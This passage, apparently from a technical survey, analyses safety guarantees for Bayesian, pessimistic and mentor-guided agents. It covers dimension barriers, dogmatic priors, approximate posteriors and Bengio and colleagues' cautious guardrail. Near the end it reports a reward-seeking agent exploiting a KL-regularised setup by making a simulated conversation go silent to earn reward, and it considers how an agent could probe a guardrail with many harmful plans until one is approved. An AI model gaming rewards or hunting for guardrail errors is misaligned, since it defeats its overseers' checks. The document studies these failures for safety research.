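| Squared-exponential | (log T)^(n+1) | √T (log T)^((n+1)/2) | √T (log T)^(n/4) |

For Matérn kernels, where a higher ν means smoother functions, the upper and lower bounds on regret match. Reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10^(2+n/ν) steps, which is Stone's formula with ν in place of s.

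In the regret bounds for the squared-exponential kernel, the dimension affects the power of ln T but not the power of T. This suggests that the kernel needs far fewer queries, but the logarithmic factor can still be enormous. With ten dimensions and a million steps, (ln T)^11 is about 3.5 × 10^12. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on regret in ten dimensions stays above T until T reaches about 5 × 10^17. The true regret could be much lower, since the lower bound grows more slowly.

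The computation also grows exponentially with dimension. Amani and colleagues assume a finite set of choices, and SafeOpt works on a grid. With ten levels for each of n coordinates, the grid has 10^n points, and the program has to check each one for safety. The size of the grid has little effect on the safety margin, because β depends on the number of points only through its logarithm. After 1,000 steps, with a permitted failure probability of 5%, going from three coordinates to twenty widens the margin from about 7 standard deviations to 11, but the program would have to check 10^20 points. SafeOpt's bound on how long it takes to find a near-best treatment also grows with the number of grid points in the safe region it can reach.

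Computing m(x) and v(x) also requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each measurement. With the standard method, the number of operations grows as the cube of the number of measurements, so 10,000 measurements require about 10^12 operations and a million require about 10^18.

The squared-exponential kernel needs relatively few measurements because it assumes that the function is very smooth. Functions that fit it have infinitely many derivatives, and their exact values in any small region determine them everywhere else, which rules out a sudden cliff. The guarantees also assume that the designer has chosen the correct length scale for the kernel, which is the distance over which the function's values stay similar. An n-dimensional unit cube contains roughly (1/length scale)^n regions that reveal little about one another, so when the length scale is short, the constants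 in the guarantees make the number of measurements exponential in n again.

A long length scale avoids the exponential number of queries by assuming that even very different patients respond similarly. If the designer of the dosing program chose too long a scale for kidney function, the program would certify the full dose for the patient with weak kidneys based on safe results from the 400 healthy adults.

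## Whether either route escapes the other's barrier

The number of dimensions does not appear in the learning bounds for prior-based agents, and a regularity-based agent mostly has to compare distances, so each family appears to avoid the other's barrier. But dimension can still affect the bounds through the prior weight of the true environment, and the default learner that proposes actions for a regularity-based agent can still require heavy computation.

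### How a prior can hide dimension

Suppose the dosing program's world-models differ only in one function, which gives each patient's risk from a full dose. A patient is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, and the only assumption about the risk function is that it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L. Infinitely many functions satisfy this condition, so the designer makes a finite list, called an ε-net, with a member within ε of each one. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov showed in 1959 that the shortest such list has about exp(c(L/ε)^n) members, where c depends on n but not on L/ε.

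An example shows why the list is so long. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the cube can be divided into 5^10 (about 9.8 million) cells, each 0.2 wide. In each cell, the risk can either rise to 0.1 above a baseline at the centre or dip to 0.1 below it, returning to the baseline at the edge. Each choice is independent of the others. Two functions that differ in any cell are 0.2 apart at its centre, so no function on the list can be closer than 0.1 to both. The list therefore needs at least 2^(9.8 million) members. If they all get equal prior weight, ln(1/w(μ)) is at least 6.8 million nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats). This is a lower limit, and the formula with c = 1 gives 10^10 nats.

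So ln(1/w(μ)) grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the number of queries for a similarity-based learner also increases with the number of cells. If the risk in one cell gives no information about the risk in the next, both Bayesian and similarity-based agents have to learn about each cell separately.

A true environment that is a 1,000-bit program has a weight w(μ) of 2^−1000 under a simplicity prior, so ln(1/w(μ)) is 693 nats. The difference between 693 nats and 10^10 nats matters in every bound. With an imagined penalty of 2,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the number of override steps is 20,000 times ln(1/w(μ)). That is 14 million steps for 693 nats and 2 × 10^14 for 10^10 nats, or about six million years at one step per second. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem requires 1 − β to be smaller than w(μ). This means 1 − β would have about 300 zeros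 after the decimal point in the first case and more than four billion in the second.

### When a simplicity prior helps

The 693 nats stay almost the same however many measurements the program records. Suppose a full dose is dangerous when kidney function is below 0.4. With twenty measurements instead of one, the description also has to specify which measurement matters, which takes about four more bits.

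Most functions on the list have no such short description. Numbering e^(10^10) functions takes about 14.4 billion bits. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than that. A simplicity prior therefore removes the dependence on dimension only when the true function has a short program in the language the prior uses to measure length. For a typical Lipschitz function, it does no better than equal weights.

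Simplicity also helps agents that have no prior over world-models. As the last section showed, a program given that the physician follows one of 101 rules needs at most 100 questions in any number of dimensions. The number of questions stays small because there are few plausible candidates, and Bayes' rule is one of several ways to use them.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but a universal language can run programs written in any other, given a translator of fixed length. The choice of language is therefore fairly harmless for pure prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates, its number of errors is at most a multiple of that program's length, so a different language adds at most a constant to this bound.

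Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents that choose actions have no such protection. Their main example is the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier. The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and a computable policy π, such as always giving half a dose. It then defines an environment ν that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives ν a weight of one half and multiplies all the original weights by 0.005.

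As long as the agent follows π, ν and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can shift belief from one to the other. The agent stays 99% sure of ν and expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from π. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

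This prior is almost as good as the ordinary one by the measure used in the learning bounds, ln(1/w(μ)), because multiplying a weight by 0.005 adds only 5.3 nats. A small ln(1/w(μ)) is therefore not enough for an agent that must choose what to explore.

One reply is to allow only natural languages, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe Müller's attempt to find a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another option is to require short translators between the chosen language and a standard one. In the example, seven bits are enough to run ordinary programs in the dogmatic language. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe π and the ordinary language, so it is also short if π is simple. The requirement would exclude dogmas about complicated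 policies but might well allow "always give half a dose". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out that the standard language itself must still be chosen.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that its influence fades if the predictor first receives a large body of existing knowledge, perhaps all of science. That is a good answer for a predictor, but no amount of existing knowledge corrects the dogmatic prior, because ν agrees with the ordinary prior on all of it and differs only on what happens after the agent itself departs from π.

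Exploration would settle the question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent plans for one randomly drawn world-model at a time, as Kosoy's agent does. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever language it uses. But BayesExp has to take actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely harmful or dangerous, which rules it out wherever there are traps.

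A mentor can explore more safely. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the mentor's actions enter the history as if the agent had taken them. If the mentor departs from π, any reward that follows refutes ν at once. Their performance bound holds for any prior that includes the true environment, so the dogmatic language raises the 693 nats in the earlier example only to about 698.

Their safety condition depends more on the choice of language. If a change of language makes the shortest program that recognises a bad event ten bits longer, the imagined penalty must be about a thousand times larger, which greatly weakens the performance bound. For a designer who relies on a mentor, how the language describes disasters therefore matters much more than how it describes the rest of the world.

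### How a distance rule can hide computation

Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a default learner, and the one they use for smooth states works through a list of policies. The list is a cover of the policy class, so every policy in the class has a counterpart on the list that disagrees with it on at most 1/T of states. If the class has VC dimension d, the list may need up to (41T)^d policies, which is about 10^56 for T = 10,000 and d = 10.

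Like Hedge, the learner keeps a weight for each policy. The weights start equal. After each random query, the learner takes every policy that disagreed with the mentor and divides its weight by about 2.7. This closely resembles Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, except that the hypotheses concern what the physician would do instead of how drugs work.

The length of the list affects computation far more than learning. The number of mistakes depends on the logarithm of the length, which is 129 nats here. If states arrive independently and the mentor corrects every step, Plaut and colleagues' bound comes to about 200 mistakes. But the learner must store and update 10^56 weights. At 10^18 updates per second, a single round would take 10^38 seconds.

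More measurements can raise the limit on the list's length. If the physician compares a weighted sum of n measurements with a cutoff, the class of possible rules has VC dimension n + 1. For twenty measurements and the same T, the limit rises to about 10^118. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that computing the cover takes a lot of computation and suggest that future work could use existing techniques to avoid listing it explicitly.

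### Learning without the list

Those techniques replace the list with an optimiser that finds the policy best fitting the answers so far, a task called empirical risk minimisation. Theorists treat the optimiser as an oracle, a black box that returns a result in one unit of time, and call a method oracle-efficient if it runs quickly with the oracle's help. Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that an oracle isn't enough for efficient learning if an adversary can choose the data freely, even when the list of policies is finite.

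Smooth data make the problem easier. States are σ-smooth if no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed base distribution. With σ = 1, states are drawn independently from the base distribution, and smaller values give the adversary more control. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that calls the optimiser once per step. It adds random noise to the optimiser's objective, so a single new answer is unlikely to change the chosen policy abruptly. The method needs samples from the base distribution.

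There is also a proven limit for "proper" learners, which choose a policy before they see the next state. With an exact optimiser, any such learner needs a running time of at least about σ^(−1/2), although the data required grows only with ln(1/σ). *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) proves a similar limit of about √(d/σ) for learners with low enough regret, and compares it with the explicit list, whose running time grows like a power of σ^(−d). For d = 10 and σ = 0.01, ignoring constants, √(d/σ) is about 32 while σ^(−d) is 10^20. The known lower bounds therefore leave a lot of room for faster algorithms. It is an open question whether some harder cases require time exponential in d.

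The smoothness parameter σ can also depend on the state dimension. Suppose a robot arm has ten joints whose angles, each on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most 0.1 per step. Its next state always lies in a cube 0.2 wide. About 9.8 million such cubes fill the state space, and any base distribution must give at least one of them a probability of at most one in 9.8 million. If the arm can reach the centre of every cube, 1/σ is at least 9.8 million. Plaut and colleagues' bound on mistakes includes a term proportional to 1/σ, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of joints. The dosing program avoids this if its patients arrive independently.

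Later work removed the need to know the base distribution. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (Block, Rakhlin and Shetty, 2024) proved that the share of steps on which the optimiser's best fit errs, with no added noise, shrinks towards zero if some policy in the class fits the data on average. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) dropped that condition. Its method gives each past state a fresh random weight before each call to the optimiser, and requires neither σ nor T as an input. The method's regret is about d√(T/σ), within a factor of √d of the best possible.

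These are large improvements over a list of 10^56 policies, but they don't yet give Plaut and colleagues the default learner they need. The list-based learner's mistakes grow in proportion to ln T, while the efficient methods' bounds grow with √T. Plaut and colleagues say that typical bounds of that size are not good enough for their final reduction.

The arithmetic shows where the problem lies. If a learner makes √k mistakes over k random queries, the first reduction allows T/√k mistakes over T steps, which is at least √T. Each mistake adds a risk of up to Lε. To keep queries in unfamiliar states below T, ε can't be much smaller than T^(−1/n). The bound on total added risk is then at least about

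L × T^(1/2 − 1/n).

This shrinks as T grows only if there is one measurement. For ten measurements and a hundred million steps, it is about 1,600 times L, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Block, Rakhlin and Shetty prove that plain empirical risk minimisation, the simplest method, can make about √(dT) mistakes on smooth data even if one policy in the class is always right, so a better analysis can't give it a lower bound. Block and Simchowitz gave an efficient algorithm in 2022 for linear rules, such as a weighted sum with a cutoff, whose number of mistakes grows only logarithmically, but it requires a known base distribution. A physician in that setting doesn't need the list of 10^118 policies. Richer classes remain a problem, and for many of them it is intractable to find the exact best fit, as the oracle is assumed to do. Theorists assume an oracle because methods such as gradient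 descent work well in practice.

### Two readings of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, and its kernel encodes an assumption about how smooth those functions are. Computing the posterior requires only matrix algebra, so a Gaussian process avoids the most severe part of the computational barrier. The certification rule from the last section can use either of two assumptions about the safety score g.

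The Bayesian reading treats g as a random draw from the prior. After the measurements, g(x) has a normal distribution with mean m(x) and variance v(x), so a margin of a few standard deviations makes an error unlikely. The last section's margin of 11 standard deviations, which allows a 5% chance of failure, relies on this reading.

In the fixed-norm reading, g is one particular unknown function, and only the measurement noise is random. The designer assumes that g has a norm of at most B, where the norm measures how much a function varies by the kernel's standards. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all treatments and all times,

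|g(x) − m(x)| ≤ (B + R√(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) × √v(x),

where R is the size of the noise and γ_t is the information gain. Suppose the program has made 1,000 measurements so far apart that none reveals much about the others, which is common in many dimensions, and that the noise is as large as the typical variation in g. The margin is then about B + 26 standard deviations.

The norm can also grow exponentially with dimension. A function made of N separate kernel-shaped bumps of height h has a norm of about h√N. With one bump of height 0.1 in each of 10^10 regions, B is 10,000. For a margin of 0.1, the program would then need a standard deviation of 0.00001 at each treatment it certifies, which would take about 10^10 measurements of that treatment. If the margin only had to be 11 standard deviations, about 12,000 measurements would be enough.

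A 2005 result by Kakade, Seeger and Foster connects the norm to prior weight. When an agent predicts with a weighted list of world-models, the log-probability it assigns to the data is at most ln(1/w(μ)) below the true model's. For a Gaussian process with a suitable noise model, the corresponding bound is about B²/2 + γ_T. In the example, B²/2 is 50 million nats, so the dimension affects the prior here too.

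The two readings give different safety guarantees. If a hospital used the Bayesian margin for 1,000 drugs whose safety functions were random draws from the prior, it could expect at most about 50 to breach the limit. This is an average over drugs, so the program might be almost certain to fail on a particular unusual one. The fixed-norm margin limits the chance of failure to 5% for every drug whose safety function has norm at most B, even if an adversary picks the drug.

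Neither guarantee implies the other. For the usual kernels, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability 1, so the fixed-norm theorem excludes the functions that the Bayesian reading treats as typical. Under a squared-exponential kernel, a sudden cliff violates both assumptions, since it has prior probability zero and no finite norm. Measurements can't confirm the norm bound B, because a function can match all of them and still vary by any amount in between.

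## Whether approximate posteriors keep the safety guarantee

The priors of the pessimistic agents are much richer than a Gaussian process, so anyone who builds such an agent has to approximate its posterior. Researchers have approximated Bayesian prediction with some success since 2009. But the safety guarantees depend on world-models so unlikely that they hardly affect ordinary predictions, and an approximation that predicts well may still fail to preserve those guarantees.

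### Small model classes and trained networks

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, kept the Bayesian arithmetic exact and reduced the set of world-models. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, stores its history as a string of bits. Each world-model is a tree that uses up to D of the latest bits to assign a probability to the next one. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D, but context tree weighting averages over all of them, giving smaller trees more weight, in time proportional to D. To plan, the agent samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look best so far.

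The agent started each task without knowing the rules. The table shows its average reward per step, with the experience and computing time it needed to reach or come close to the best possible play.

| Task | Reward per step | Steps of experience | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
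| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

In Tiger, the agent can listen at two doors before it opens one. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. In Extended Tiger, the agent must also stand up before opening a door, so it has to plan several steps ahead. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that compares only first actions, the score on Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They also tested the agent on a version of the video game Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which it sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

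These tasks don't test safety, because every mistake is recoverable and the agent learns by making many of them. Full Bayesian exploration required too much computation, so Veness and colleagues had the agent act at random much of the time early in training. With their settings for the Tiger task, random actions alone would open the door hiding the tiger about 3,000 times in the first 25,000 steps.

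The set of trees also leaves out μ_E, the world-model in which event E ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem depends on μ_E. A tree can represent "no reward after E" only while E is among the bits it uses. In Pacman it uses 96 bits, which cover fewer than four steps.

A newer approach skips the posterior and trains a neural network to output the predictions directly. Researchers call this amortisation because it spreads the computation of one large training run over many predictions, each of which then takes little compute. The designer repeatedly draws a world-model from the prior, generates data from it, and trains the network to predict each item from the items before it. The penalty for each prediction, called the log loss, is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the item that came next. Bayes' rule gives the predictions with the lowest average penalty, so a perfectly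 trained network would match the exact Bayesian predictor. In the dosing example, the designer would simulate millions of hospitals, some where the kidneys clear the drug and some where the liver does. The network would then take the real hospital's 400 records as input and make its prediction in one pass.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Learning Universal Predictors* to imitate Solomonoff's prior. They ran random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopped each after 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for such data, so they also trained networks on a simpler source for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions. Their largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched these predictions on sequences of 256 symbols, the length in training.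 On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, and LSTMs, an older type of network, did best.

Amortisation also works on practical problems. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables, classified data in tables of up to 10,000 rows better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Language models may do something similar when they learn a task from examples in a prompt. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes this as amortised Bayesian prediction, in which training builds the inference procedure into the network's fixed parameters.

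The theorems about exact predictors may not carry over to approximate ones. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's 2018 argument that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's method can have any of its optimality properties.

### How unlikely a warning can be

Suppose that, after watching the mentor for a while, the agent gives the true world-model μ a weight of one half. Suppose also that describing E takes 20 extra bits, so c_E = 2^−20. The warning model μ_E then has a weight of

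w(μ_E) = c_E w(μ) = 2^−21 ≈ 4.8 × 10^−7.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees at most a 1% chance that the agent is the first to cause E only if 1 − β, the share of its belief that the agent may ignore, is no more than about 5 × 10^−9.

An agent that approximates its posterior by drawing models at random will sample μ_E about once in two million draws. With 10,000 draws, it has a 0.5% chance of sampling μ_E at all. A 99% chance takes nearly ten million draws, which may be feasible, but every extra bit in the description of E doubles that number. If E takes 40 bits to describe, the agent needs about ten trillion draws for the same chance.

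A trained network has a related problem, which Li and Teng analyse exactly. They define η as the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence relative to the exact Bayesian predictor, averaged over the prior. They measure prediction error as the sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities. On average over the prior, the approximation adds at most 0.69η to this error. But in a particular world with prior weight w, it can add an error of order η/w, and no better analysis can reduce that in general.

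The proof that this bound is the best possible uses a network that predicts perfectly except after a history that is very unlikely under the prior but certain in one particular world. After that history, the network guesses as if flipping a coin. Each guess adds at most one bit of error, and only in the rare cases where the history occurs, so an error allowance of η allows about η/w guesses. With η = 0.001 and a history as rare as μ_E, the network could guess for about 2,100 steps in a row while raising its average error by less than 0.001.

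Training does little to correct such an error. If a network assigned a thousandth of the proper probability to the disaster that μ_E predicts, its expected log loss would rise by only about four millionths of a bit. The disaster may also be missing from the training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on 64 million sequences. A sample of that size would include about 30 sequences from a world with the weight of μ_E, and probably none if E took 40 bits to describe. Li and Teng note that a network can assign zero probability to something that never appeared in its training data.

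They suggest that the gap between average and worst-case error helps explain why language models do so well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks. But low average error is not enough for safety. The guarantee relies on μ_E to stop the agent from causing E when μ is the true world, including when E does damage that never shows up in the rewards. μ_E therefore matters even though, with a weight of 4.8 × 10^−7, it is very unlikely to be the real world. If the network loses μ_E, this protection disappears while its forecasts in μ remain excellent.

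A network that outputs only average predictions also doesn't provide the separate world-models that a worst-case planner needs to compare. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is easier to combine with such a network, since it maximises expected value and gets its caution from the imagined reward of −L. For μ_E alone to reduce the expected value of causing E from 1 to −1, L must be about 4.2 million. A penalty this large makes the agent take unlikely disasters into account, but it magnifies the network's errors about them just as much. An error of one in a million in the predicted probability of punishment shifts the expected value by about 4. If the predicted probability is too low, the agent may cause E, and if it is too high, the agent keeps handing control to the mentor unnecessarily.

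### Searching for the worst plausible theory

A system can search for a dangerous world-model instead of relying on random sampling to produce one. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, described earlier, does this by replacing a sum over all theories with a search for the most pessimistic plausible one. The search only has to compare theories, so it doesn't need the total that Bayes' rule divides by, which is often the hardest part of the posterior to compute.

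Their simplest version picks the theory τ with the largest product

P(τ | data) × P(harm | τ, action)

and uses that theory's estimate of the risk. Suppose the true theory has become the most probable one. The chosen theory has at least as large a product and no more weight, so its risk estimate must be at least as high as the true risk. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the theories are all distinct, the true theory eventually reaches the top, but the proof doesn't give a time by which it happens. This version therefore doesn't protect against a fatal first mistake.

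Another version holds from the start, even when the observations depend on one another. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the weight of the true theory τ* rarely falls far below its prior weight, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ max over τ of [P(τ | data) × P(harm | τ, action)] / (δ P(τ*)).

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the bound is 20,480 times the largest product. If any theory's product exceeds 1/20,480, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

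The guardrail described earlier is tighter. It takes the highest risk under any theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. Suppose the dosing program gives K a weight of 1% and H a weight of 99%, and a full dose is certain to kill this patient under K but has a 2% chance of doing so under H. The average risk is about 3%. The product rule picks H, since 0.99 × 0.02 is larger than 0.01 × 1, and estimates the risk at 2%. With a rejection threshold of C = 10%, both estimates would allow the dose. If α is at most 0.01, the tighter guardrail includes K, estimates the risk at 100% and rejects the dose.

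Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on the exploding slot machine. Each of its ten arms has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the payout. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds roughly what the best arm pays on average. They ran each setting for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. The comparison included a guardrail that used the posterior average and one that used the true risk, which would normally be unknown.

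With a small enough C, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths. With C = 0.1 it allowed many, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each cause an explosion 93% of the time. The posterior average prevented all deaths at small C but allowed frequent deaths at larger C, usually with less reward than the cheating guardrail. At intermediate α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the posterior average. With α near 0, the cautious guardrail overestimated the risks so much that raising C hardly helped. With α near 1 and C = 0.1, deaths came early enough to reduce the total reward too.

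A separate test measured the guardrail's risk estimates while an agent pulled arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. For large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires, but it usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 50%. Most of the overestimates came from safer arms, so the overall rate hid these more important underestimates.

In a problem with far more than 1,024 theories, the search may miss some, which can only make it less cautious, because the worst theory it finds can't be worse than the worst one that exists. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training a network to propose theories, with settings that favour the most cautious ones.

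They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent seeking reward tries 10,000 different harmful plans, and the guardrail's errors are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A guardrail can therefore be accurate on ordinary plans and still fail against a capable planner. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, the cautious system mentioned earlier, faces the same problem.

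### Inputs unlike the training data

Neural networks offer a more direct test of whether approximating the posterior more closely improves safety. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training normally fixes at single values. It predicts by averaging over many networks drawn from this distribution. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose distribution came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. Even for small networks, sampling took hours on eight powerful processors.

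On ordinary test photographs, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the standard way. On heavily pixelated photographs, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network. Adding fog or brightness to images of handwritten digits reduced one Bayesian network's accuracy to the level of random guessing, while a group of ten standard networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

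Izmailov and colleagues trace the failure to directions in which the training data never vary. The corner pixels in the digit images are always black, which is stored as zero. The weights on those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a corner pixel lights up later, weights drawn at random from that prior multiply it and disturb the prediction. Standard training pushes unused weights towards zero, so a standard network ignores the new signal.

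For an agent that can ask for help, ignoring the new signal may be worse. Suppose the dosing program records kidney function as the difference from normal, which was zero for all 400 earlier patients. A standard network would ignore kidney function and confidently recommend a full dose for the patient with weak kidneys. Ten standard networks would tend to agree, since training pushes the weight on kidney function towards zero in each. Networks drawn from the accurate posterior would disagree, so their average would be a poor prediction, but the disagreement would be a good reason to call the physician.

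The same conflict arises with Izmailov and colleagues' remedy, a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data don't vary. It improved accuracy on altered images, but with such a prior the dosing program would ignore kidney function because it had not varied so far. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use a prior that depends on the new inputs and becomes less certain as they move away from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data. This approach seems more suitable for an agent with a mentor.

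Rougher approximations have also done well on naturally occurring changes in the data. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from normal mice, then tested nine approximate methods on narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories, and rats. Averaging over networks generally improved accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches the share of correct answers). The best methods combined several independently trained networks.

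Averaging also often made it easier to choose which cases to leave to an expert, which is close to what a mentor-based agent needs. It did not help identify recordings on which human scorers disagreed. These results show that staying closer to the exact posterior is not a reliable way to choose a method. They don't contradict Izmailov and colleagues, who studied different approximations and different changes in the data.

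Bayesian methods may help most when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding standard scores when there were at most 5,000 training images.

However, the precision in these tests is far below what the safety theorem needs. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes a Bayesian way to adapt language models to new tasks. On questions from fields unlike its training data, its average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 11.1 percentage points for computer science, 12.9 for health and 16.5 for law, the smallest gaps among the methods compared. On engineering questions, its gap was 20.4 points, compared with 12.8 for a simpler method. Such estimates can help decide which answers a person should check, but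 they can't distinguish a risk of one in two million from no risk.

### When an unlikely hypothesis becomes a loophole

Unlikely hypotheses can also make an agent more dangerous. Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving too far from a base model trained to imitate people. They usually measure this distance by the KL divergence. If the agent reliably does something to which the base model assigns probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q) nats, which is infinite when q is zero.

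Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protects only against actions the base model rules out, which may be far fewer than the actions people would refuse to take. A Bayesian imitator learns to give reasonable probability to whatever its demonstrators do. In a new situation, it must also give some probability to things they would never do, because it has too little evidence to exclude them.

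Their proof uses hypotheses built like μ_E. For each model of the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until event E and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the imitator keeps at least a 2^−Δ share of its posterior weight on such policies until E happens, however much data it sees. After E, the agent can follow one of them with a total penalty of at most Δ bits. For Δ = 20, this bound is 13.9 nats, however long the agent then runs.

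The bound on the cost contains no term for the amount of training data. More data help only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. In a simulated conversation, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that score. A strict limit kept the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral below 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

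With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats at the start to establish the silence and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. A second language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral's teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent.

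Mixtral would show a behaviour with a log-probability of −10 nats about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment involved a harmless failure and a weak agent, and it didn't test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe. But it shows that a trained network can keep simple, unlikely hypotheses that an optimiser can exploit. Networks therefore don't always lose the tail of the distribution, but nobody knows which parts they keep, or with what weight.

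Cohen and colleagues' solution is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. Suppose the demonstrator is a physician, and one model assigns probability 0.9 to a full dose and 0.1 to a half dose, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator assigns 0.2 to the full dose and 0.1 to the half dose, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.7. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the physician does. An agent that stays within a given KL distance of the imitator is then also within that distance of the physician.

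The drawback is how often the imitator may query the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, proves that the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum. The query probability could therefore fall only slightly faster than t^(−1/3) and still be about 1% after a million steps. The paper also bounds the KL divergence between the imitator and the demonstrator over t steps by a multiple of t^(2/3). With two actions, a prior weight of one half for the demonstrator and α = 0.005, the multiple is about 1,000, so the bound falls below one nat per step only after about a billion steps.

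Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version of this imitator to test. A group of networks might be used in place of the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

### Training for rare disasters

Designers can also train the network in ways that give rare worlds more weight. If a family of worlds makes up a share λ of the training data, Li and Teng's bound on the extra error, averaged over that family, is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1%, η/λ is 0.1, compared with about 2,100 for a single world as unlikely as μ_E. A related method sorts worlds into categories during training and minimises the largest excess loss in any category, so that good results in common worlds can't offset bad ones in rare worlds.

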